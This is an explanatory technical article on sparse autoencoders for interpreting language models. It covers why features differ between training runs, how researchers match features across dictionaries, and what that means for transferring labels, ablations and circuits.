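# Shared and configuration-specific features in sparse autoencoders, and what they mean for transfer

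## What sparse autoencoders learn and what transfer means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, think each direction may correspond to something the larger network represents, such as a language or a legal citation. They label the directions, use them to detect concepts, and delete or amplify them to change what the network does. This work usually uses a single SAE, trained once. Training another on the same network with a different random seed or different text produces directions that only partly match the first set, so a finding from one run may not hold in another.

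### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. These numbers are called activations, and a single coordinate of the vector is called a neuron. SAEs usually work on the output of a layer's feedforward block (MLP) or on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

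Many neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We therefore can't interpret a network just by labelling each neuron with one concept.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the interference between them is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once. On this account, a neuron is an arbitrary axis that partly overlaps with many concept directions.

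Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model must guess among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron, so finding one does not prove that the model has a clean set of underlying directions.

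### The autoencoder step by step

An SAE represents an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers using $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used up to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

The encoder computes how active each feature is:

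$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives a raw score $a_i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder then adds up what remains:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same vector for each feature's encoder and decoder directions. Later SAEs mostly learn the two separately, so comparing two SAEs can give different results for encoders and decoders.

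Training runs the network over a large body of text and adjusts the SAE's weights to shrink the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. With more features than dimensions and no other constraint, that task would be easy and the result meaningless. The original recipe therefore adds a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

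The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features, or L0, but that count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 penalty has a slope, but an SAE could halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. The standard recipe prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Because the L1 penalty depends on the size of activations, it also pulls them toward zero even when a feature is plainly present, which makes reconstruction worse. This shrinkage is harder to remove, but three later designs avoid it.

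| Architecture | When feature *i* keeps its score | What sets the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | The score is positive | The penalty weight λ |
| TopK | The score is among the *k* largest for that input | *k*, exactly |
| BatchTopK | The score is among the *n* × *k* largest in a batch of *n* inputs | *k*, on average |
| JumpReLU | The score exceeds a threshold learned for that feature | The weight of a penalty on L0 |

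TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted for their large SAEs, needs no sparsity penalty, but it uses the same number of features on every token, regardless of how much information the token carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) applied the limit to the whole batch instead of each token, and found that their SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Because the batch limit makes a feature's activity depend on the other inputs in the batch, they replace it after training with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations that survived in a number of batches. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which penalise the number of active features (L0) directly and use an approximate gradient to train through the jumps. This number can't be set in advance, so reaching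 a target requires a search over penalty weights.

### Why two dictionaries need matching

The numbering of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates this with a shuffled SAE, made by reordering the encoder's rows and reordering the decoder's columns to match. The shuffled SAE computes the same function with the same features, but a weight-by-weight comparison with the original would make the two look unrelated. Independent runs start from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect feature 411 in one to correspond to feature 411 in the other.

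Any comparison therefore begins with a matching, a rule that pairs features across the two SAEs by similarity. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the distance between two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ of equal size as

$$\min_{P}\, \lVert D - D'P \rVert_F$$

where $P$ ranges over all reorderings of the columns and the norm adds up the squared differences of all entries and takes the root. The distance is zero exactly when the dictionaries contain the same directions in some order.

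Whether two runs should come close to zero is a question that Ghosh and colleagues also answer formally, for an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it. The two converge to the same features, up to order, as the data grow, provided that:

- both runs minimise the same objective;
- the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution;
- training gets close to the best attainable loss;
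- every solution with the best loss contains the same features.

The last two conditions are doubtful for real SAEs. The SAE loss is non-convex, with many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one a run ends in. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose there are two true features, at right angles, and an SAE with two features, only one of which may be active at a time. If one SAE feature responds to both true features and outputs the point halfway between them, while the other never fires, the total loss is 1, although 0 is attainable. Every gradient is zero, so training can stop there.

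Even perfect optimisation would not guarantee that an SAE finds the true features. Tang and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums of true feature directions, and show that an SAE with more features than the true number still has many solutions with zero reconstruction loss, some of which recover none of the true features. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right dictionary, and two runs with equally low loss may have found different ones.

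### What makes up a configuration

A training run's configuration consists of its random seed, the text that supplies the activations, the number of training tokens, the dictionary size, the sparsity level and the architecture. A new seed changes the path that training takes but not the objective. More tokens from the same source bring the sample closer to the full distribution and give training more time to converge. A different corpus, dictionary size, sparsity level or architecture changes the objective, so two runs that differ in any of these could learn different features even if both reached their optimum.

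### The hope of one true dictionary

Early work on SAEs looked for an underlying set of features, rather than just a convenient description of a network's activations. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that activations are sparse sums of unknown "ground truth network features" and wanted a dictionary with a close copy of each. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether networks are built from features, but conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited size would return "some idealized set of features", which smaller dictionaries would summarise. When they enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features, one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three, one of which responded to strings that encode ordinary text. On this view, dictionaries differ in how finely they divide the same underlying features.

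If the conjecture were true, an auditor might be able to use a complete list of features to check that a model has no mechanism for lying. Paulo and Belrose trace this hope to earlier writing in the field. Transfer would also be almost automatic, since large enough SAEs would all converge on the same list.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, present evidence against such a list. Adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one often improved the smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. An SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions often split them into further parts, so the larger dictionary's features were not elementary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, revive the idea in a form that allows for variation. They argue that if elementary features exist, SAEs of increasing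 size with suitable sparsity should recover more and more of them, starting with the most common in the data. On two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE they trained. This is hard to reconcile with completely arbitrary dictionaries, but about 30% of the features lacked a match in at least one larger SAE.

### What one may want to transfer

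A result found with one SAE transfers if it also holds with another SAE, dataset or model. The requirements for transfer depend on the result.

**Reconstruction quality** is a property of the whole SAE. One measure is explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Another is how much worse the network predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. How good a reconstruction looks depends on the scale used. With the output of the 16-million-feature SAE in place of its real activations, GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero, but it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

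**A feature's label** is a short description of what activates it. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write the description from sample texts and then use it to predict the feature's activations on other samples. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The label transfers if it also predicts the activations of the feature's counterpart.

Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no tasks, trained a classifier on each SAE feature separately, and kept the best feature for each task. Such a classifier can transfer to another SAE in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the other SAE also has some feature that does the task well, so the concept is still available. The stronger sense requires the trained classifier to work unchanged on the matched feature.

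The effect of intervening on a feature depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they ablated it, by removing its contribution and running the rest of the network, this mainly lowered the predicted score for "s" as the next token. The effect would transfer if ablating the feature's counterpart in another autoencoder also mainly lowered that score.

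A **circuit** is a set of features, often in several layers, together with the influences between them that produce a behaviour. It is the hardest result to reproduce in a second SAE, because every feature needs a counterpart and the influences between them must also hold. If each of five features independently had a 30% chance of a counterpart, all five would have one about once in 400 attempts. Real features are not independent in this way, but the example shows how quickly the chance of a complete match falls as the number of features grows.

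### From matching to transfer

If most of one SAE's features have no counterpart in another, findings made with that SAE seem likely to transfer poorly when training conditions change. Labels and ablations apply to individual features, so they can't carry over to an SAE that lacks those features. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different seeds on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, shared only 30% of their features. Features that match only moderately well can also differ in meaning. In one such pair that Ghosh and colleagues examined, one feature responded to medical vocabulary and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Barez and colleagues conclude that instability across seeds limits the reliability of claims about individual features.

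Inferring from the count of shared features that a finding won't transfer also requires assuming that the finding depends on particular features, that those features are among the unmatched ones, and that nothing else in the second dictionary can serve the same function. The shared fraction weights all features equally, but a finding may depend on one feature that recurs in every run.

Results about the whole dictionary are the clearest exception. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of features passed a strict test of correspondence at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Yet reconstruction and the accuracy of single-feature classifiers both stayed close to those of the 500-million-token SAE. The classifier result is transfer in the weak sense, since a different feature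 may do the task in each SAE.

Unmatched features may also describe the same subspace in different ways. Two pairs of directions can span the same plane even if no direction in one pair resembles any in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which features that do not reappear individually across seeds jointly span subspaces that do. An intervention on the whole subspace might therefore transfer to an autoencoder trained with a different seed, even though a label for one of these features would not.

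For interventions on single features, similarity between two features is at best a proxy for whether intervening on them has the same effect. Ablating a feature subtracts $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the layer's activations, so ablating a counterpart with nearly the same decoder direction and feature activations should cause nearly the same change at that layer. But later layers may amplify a small difference between the two changes or eliminate a large one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs pass a test on the network's output and how many have closely aligned decoder directions.

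## Choosing the training runs to compare

Two training runs can end with similar dictionaries because the data led both to the same features, or because both started from the same weights and stayed close to them. Matching the features afterwards can't distinguish these explanations, so the runs have to be chosen to tell them apart.

### Changing one setting at a time

Testing whether a finding from an SAE trained on web text would hold in one trained on scientific papers requires a choice about the random seed. Two SAEs of the same size with the same seed usually start from identical weights, and whatever remains of those weights after training will count as agreement. If the seed changes along with the text, any disagreement could come from either.

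Training several seeds on each corpus helps separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the seed. The agreement between seeds on a single corpus serves as a baseline for the agreement across corpora. If 60% of features match between seeds on the same corpus and 50% match when the corpus differs too, the change of corpus accounts for about ten points of the disagreement and the seed for the other forty.

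Some settings can't be changed without changing something else. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE on GPT-2 (an older open language model) both used just over 60 features per token, but the ReLU SAE captured 83% of the variance and the TopK SAE captured 89%. So when architectures are compared at equal sparsity, their reconstruction quality also differs.

Tuning can also affect how closely training runs agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that this agreement should be a standard measure of SAE quality. For each architecture, they tried a range of training settings and kept the one with the highest agreement across three runs. Their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, but SAEs with ordinary settings may score lower than these tuned ones. The tuning may also help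 explain why Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Paulo and Belrose have suggested that part of the disagreement comes from differences between studies in how many features are dead, meaning that they never activate.

### Initialization and batch order

The two main sources of randomness in SAE training are initialization (the choice of starting weights) and batch order (the sequence in which the SAE receives groups of activations). A single seed may control both, so readers can't tell which varied if a paper reports only that the seed changed.

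Paulo and Belrose changed only the initialization and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did the same, drawing each batch at random from a store of about 262,000 token activations with the same sampling seed in every run. Any difference between such runs comes from the starting weights. Varying both the initialization and the data order is also reasonable, and is closer to what happens when another team trains its own SAE from scratch. Varying only the batch order is a much weaker test, because all the runs share the same starting weights.

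In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) checked the released code of two studies to see what differed between training runs. In one, Song and colleagues varied the initialization and kept the batches fixed. In the other, a well-known study of a method for making SAEs more stable, the decoders all started out identical.

### The archetypal SAE dispute

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the archetypal SAE for vision models. In an ordinary SAE, a learned decoder direction can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each decoder direction is a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data.

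Learning averages over hundreds of millions of activations would be too expensive. Fel and colleagues therefore condensed the data into 32,000 centroids using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters and represents each cluster by its mean. They also allowed each direction a small correction, which gives the "relaxed" version of the method:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is a decoder direction. The rows of $C$ are the centroids, which stay fixed during training. Each row of $W$ holds one feature's averaging weights, and $\Lambda$ holds the corrections, whose size has an upper limit.

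Fel and colleagues measured stability across four runs by finding the best one-to-one pairing of features and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical dictionaries score 1. On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.927 and an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.542. They explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.3% and 89.5%. An accompanying blog post, *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), attributes the higher stability to the convex-hull constraint.

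The paper also gives a theorem on stability, but it is too weak to support this explanation. It bounds the distance between two dictionaries of $k$ features built from the same data matrix $A$ by $2\sqrt{k}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$. A weighted average of activations can't be longer than the longest activation, and this alone gives a bound at least as tight. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that two runs on the same data will agree.

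Brzozowski and Chung traced the agreement to the starting point. The published code starts with $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so each feature begins as one of the centroids. All runs used the same centroids, so they began with the same decoder. The encoder weights differed, but they could affect the decoder only through training. The ordinary TopK SAEs did not share a starting point.

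To test this explanation, Brzozowski and Chung used an example notebook that Fel and colleagues had released, which trains SAEs on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. In each of four conditions, they trained two SAEs and measured the matching distance, which is one minus the average cosine similarity under the best pairing. $R^2$ is the explained variance.

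| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: $R^2$ | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, k-means start, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the same start, the ordinary TopK SAEs agreed more closely than the archetypal ones and reconstructed the activations better. The last two rows are effectively one result, because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE with a k-means start. All the pairs with a k-means start began at distance zero, so their final distances measure how far training moved them apart, which was furthest for the archetypal pairs.

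These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of a language model, with settings taken from the released code. Brzozowski and Chung didn't repeat the original experiment on the full image dataset, and the constraint may help under other settings. But a shared starting point is enough to produce high agreement, so the original comparison doesn't show that the constraint was responsible. The experiments also don't settle whether archetypal SAEs have other advantages. For example, Fel and colleagues reported that relaxed archetypal SAEs on DINOv2 recognised the objects in artificial collages with 94% accuracy, against 81% for TopK SAEs.

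Fel and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. Two months before the critique, several of them had described instability differently in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which suggested that different starts may lead to "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same structure. If so, several dictionaries are valid, and a shared start makes every run return roughly the same one. That would let a team reuse its labels when it retrains, but it wouldn't help the labels transfer to an SAE with a different start.

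### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement between runs at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from different starting points. Stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features, but stability can come from the set-up alone.

Plotting the distance between two dictionaries during training shows whether they are similar because they converged or because they started from the same initialization. If they converged, the distance starts high and falls. If they shared an initialization, it starts at zero, and a low final distance is only weak evidence of convergence.

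Brzozowski and Chung made this plot for SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on 50 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations. They measured the average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The distance fell steadily to about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, and stayed at zero for archetypal SAEs with the k-means start. When they gave two archetypal SAEs random values of $W$ and $\Lambda$, so that only the centroids were the same, the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. Here the constraint seems to have slowed convergence, although longer training might have narrowed the gap.

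Such curves also show whether training was long enough. Song and colleagues had earlier plotted agreement over training for seven kinds of SAE and found that it rose steadily. For BatchTopK SAEs, it was still rising after 250,000 steps. If runs are still converging when training stops, a low shared fraction is partly a result of stopping too early.

Even when SAE runs converge on the same features, this doesn't prove that the features reflect something the network learned. To check this, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its SAE training on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. A large group of features recurred in almost every run on the trained GPT-2, but this group nearly vanished on the untrained one over a wide range of similarity cut-offs. Automatic labelling could have missed this difference, because labels for the untrained network's features could still score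 well.

### Activations with a large mean

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. The mean $\mu$ of a network's activations is often far from the origin. K-means centroids of these activations all include $\mu$, so they point in similar directions even if their offsets from $\mu$ are unrelated.

Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the mean from every activation (centring) reduced the average cosine similarity between pairs of centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2.

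A simple model shows how this affects matching. Suppose every vector is the sum of $\mu$ and a deviation of length $r$ at right angles to $\mu$. If two deviations have cosine similarity $c$, the full vectors have cosine similarity

$$\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + r^2 c}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + r^2}$$

This equals 0.362 if the deviations are unrelated ($c = 0$) and $\mu$ is about three quarters as long as they are. With the same lengths, a pair with $c = 0.53$ would score 0.70, the cut-off Paulo and Belrose use for shared features. The inflation shrinks as $c$ approaches 1, so it matters most for mediocre matches.

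The problem affects dictionaries whose directions stay close to the mean, as those of archetypal SAEs do. An ordinary SAE can represent the mean with its decoder bias instead, so a comparison on uncentred activations may favour the archetypal one. Fel and colleagues wrote that they had standardized each coordinate of the data, which would remove the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or library and concluded that the reported stability scores lack this correction, but those scores may have come from other code. The ablations in the table above used centred activations, so this uncertainty doesn't affect their result.

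Brzozowski and Chung recommend subtracting the mean without dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The result of that division depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which is arbitrary in a language model's residual stream.

### The shared seed of Gemma Scope

Many researchers compare published SAEs instead of training their own, so they depend on the publisher's choice of seeds. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection was initialized with the same seed.

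Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope to match features between neighbouring layers, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose think these results probably depend on the autoencoders sharing a seed, but they didn't repeat the matching with new seeds, so the size of the seed's effect is unknown.

If the report is right, Gemma Scope can't show how much features vary from seed to seed. Comparisons within the collection, such as between layers or sparsity levels, may also overstate agreement when the two SAEs have the same dimensions. Comparing a Gemma Scope SAE with one trained from a new seed avoids the problem.

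A quick way to check whether two runs started from the same weights is to compare the numbers of their matched features. Independent runs number their features arbitrarily, so if their features are matched one-to-one, on average only one pair will share a number, whatever the dictionary size. If thousands of pairs share a number, the runs almost certainly started from the same weights.

### Checklist for setting up runs

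- Choose one setting to study, and train several seeds at each value of it.
- Give every run its own starting weights in both the encoder and the decoder, and measure the distance between dictionaries before the first training step.
- State whether the runs received the same batches in the same order.
- If a new method comes with a special starting point, give the same starting point to the method it competes with.
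- Save the SAEs at regular intervals and plot the distance between them over training.
- Subtract the mean from the activations before training and before any clustering.
- For downloaded SAEs, find out which seeds the publisher used, or check whether matched features have the same numbers.

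## Measuring the similarity of two features

Suppose two SAEs, A and B, are trained separately on the same layer of the same network. Feature $i$ of A has an encoder direction $e_i$, a decoder direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$ on each input $x$. Feature $j$ of B has $e'_j$, $d'_j$ and $f'_j(x)$. A comparison can use any of the three, and two features that agree on one may differ on another. The right choice depends on the finding, because an intervention acts through the decoder direction, while a label or a classifier depends on when the feature is active.

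### Decoder cosine

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A cosine of 0.7, a common cut-off, is a looser match than it may sound, because the two directions are about 46 degrees apart and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other.

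Decoder cosine takes little compute because it needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. Leask and colleagues preferred it for that reason, and because it reflects what a feature adds to the reconstruction. They checked it against the similarity of activations, using GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between the two measures was 0.87. So in those small SAEs, features with similar decoder directions were mostly active on the same inputs.

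Features with similar decoder directions can still activate on different inputs, because the decoder direction doesn't determine when a feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a TopK SAE in which a feature learns the correct decoder direction but almost never activates, because other features outscore it. By decoder cosine, this feature could perfectly match one that activates regularly in another SAE. A label from the second SAE would then predict activations that almost never occur in the first.

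Two features can be related in the network's computation even if their decoder cosine is low. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a layer-7 feature and a feature of the next layer's MLP output together predict a layer-8 feature. In 38,125 cases, ablating the MLP feature moved the layer-8 feature by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these, both earlier features had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the layer-8 feature. The figure was 54% in a partial check on Gemma-3-4B. This result doesn't count against using decoder cosine to compare features across seeds, because these features are causes and effects rather than counterparts. But someone reproducing a circuit can't infer the links between layers from the decoder directions.

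### Encoder cosine, and why it can disagree

Encoder cosine uses the same formula with $e_i$ and $e'_j$ in place of $d_i$ and $d'_j$. It is more directly related to when features are active than decoder cosine is, but it doesn't account for the bias or any threshold. In a TopK SAE, a feature fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so two features with the same encoder direction can fire on different tokens if the other features in their SAEs differ.

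A single feature's encoder and decoder often point in somewhat different directions. Paulo and Belrose initialized each decoder as a copy of the encoder, but the two diverged during training. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the two directions in published SAEs averaged about 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers, and was much lower on Llama-3.1-8B.

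A feature's encoder and decoder directions differ because the decoder direction has to represent the feature, while the encoder direction has to detect it without responding to similar features. For example, an SAE might have two features in a plane, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder direction of feature 1 must be at right angles to $d_2$ to avoid responding to feature 2, which makes it $(0.8, -0.6)$, and its cosine with $d_1$ is 0.8.

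A second SAE could have the same $d_1$ but a different neighbour, $(0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder direction orthogonal to this neighbour is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The two SAEs would have the same decoder direction for feature 1, but the cosine between their encoder directions for it would be only 0.28.

Real SAEs have far more features than dimensions, so an encoder direction can't be orthogonal to every other feature's decoder direction, but it still tends to tilt away from close neighbours. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, with lower values for features that had a close neighbour in the same dictionary. A feature's encoder direction therefore depends partly on the rest of the dictionary. If many of the other features change from one seed to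 the next, even a feature that recurs may have a different encoder direction.

Paulo and Belrose matched features once by their encoders and once by their decoders, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature at high similarity. For two SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, the average similarity was 0.72 for pairs on which the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Most disagreements therefore involve features that have no good match under either measure, so small differences determine which poor match they get. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports similar results for Gemma Scope and a set of domain-specific SAEs. Most features with high decoder similarity also had high encoder similarity, while a smaller group had different matches under the two measures.

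### Correlation of activations

A more direct way to ask whether two features respond to the same things is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate the activations:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \mu_i)(f'_j - \mu'_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\, \sigma'_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature's activation over all tokens. This measure suits labels and classifiers, but it depends on which text is sampled. A feature active on one token in 100,000 will probably never fire in a sample of 30,000 tokens, and its correlation is then undefined.

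Two features can also have a fairly high correlation despite a large difference in coverage. Suppose one feature is active on 1% of tokens and another on exactly half of those tokens, both at constant strength. Their correlation is 0.71. If the broader feature responded to legal citations and the narrower one only to citations of one court, a label would transfer poorly in one direction.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a correlation may be low either because the decoder directions are wrong or because the encoder activates the wrong ones. Comparing the correlation with the decoder cosine helps to tell these causes apart, since a low correlation with a high cosine suggests that the problem is in the encoder.

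*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can recover the directions of features more accurately than their activations. The researchers trained a ReLU SAE on synthetic data built from 3,072 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. The SAE's decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions, but its activations had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true activations. Keeping the decoder fixed and optimising the activations separately for each input raised the correlation to 0.975, so most of the shortfall came from the encoder. With about 12,000 true directions, the SAE failed to learn the dictionary, and optimising the activations raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

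Two SAEs could have almost the same decoder directions but different feature activations on the same token. An intervention that adds a fixed amount of a decoder direction would transfer between them, but a classifier that applies a fixed threshold to a feature's activation might not.

Correlation was also the first tool for comparing SAEs across different language models. Each model has its own coordinate axes, and often a different number of dimensions, so the cosine between two models' decoder directions is meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore paired each feature of one model with the most correlated feature of the other. It computed the correlations over 30,000 tokens of web text for two Pythia models and 22,500 for two Gemma models. Both models in a pair had to split text into the same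 tokens so that their feature activations could be compared at each position.

Many of the resulting pairs were of little interest because the features responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. Lan and colleagues removed these, along with pairs that had no top-activating token in common and, for their main results, cases where several features had the same partner. They then compared the overall arrangement of the paired decoder directions and found it more similar than under random pairing for almost all pairs of layers after the first. This result describes only the pairs left after filtering, and Lan and colleagues concluded that different SAEs don't consistently learn the same universal features. *Towards Universality* (2024) used the same kind of pairing, over a million tokens, to compare a Pythia model with Mamba, which has a different architecture.

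### From pairs of features to whole dictionaries

To compare two whole dictionaries, researchers choose a partner for each feature and average the similarities. The simplest rule is nearest-neighbour matching, which gives each feature of A the most similar feature of B. The average is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

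An early use of MMCS is in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture, an AI safety company, began by using it to check how well an SAE had recovered the known features of toy data. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so there Conjecture compared dictionaries of different sizes with each other. It reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that agree have probably both found the true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses MMCS in the original way, on a network built so that the true directions are known.

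MMCS depends on which dictionary comes first. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* notes that comparing an SAE of 1,536 features with one of 768 gives 1,536 maxima in one direction and 768 in the other. If the larger SAE contains everything in the smaller one and much else, the score is high from small to large but lower in the other direction. Several features in A can also have the same closest match in B, so MMCS can be high even when B lacks much of what A contains.

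Hungarian matching rules out shared partners. It considers every one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the two dictionaries and keeps the one with the highest total similarity. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{m}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})$$

*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports this average alongside the average for two random dictionaries. It also reports the correlation between the activations of the best-aligned features, in case the activations behave differently from the decoder directions.

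An example with three features in each dictionary shows how the rules differ. The table gives the decoder cosines.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. The similarities are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.85, so the mean is 0.85 and all three features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Hungarian matching can use B1 only once. The total similarity is highest when A1 is paired with B1 and A2 with B2, whose similarity is 0.40. The mean drops to 0.73, and only two features count as shared.

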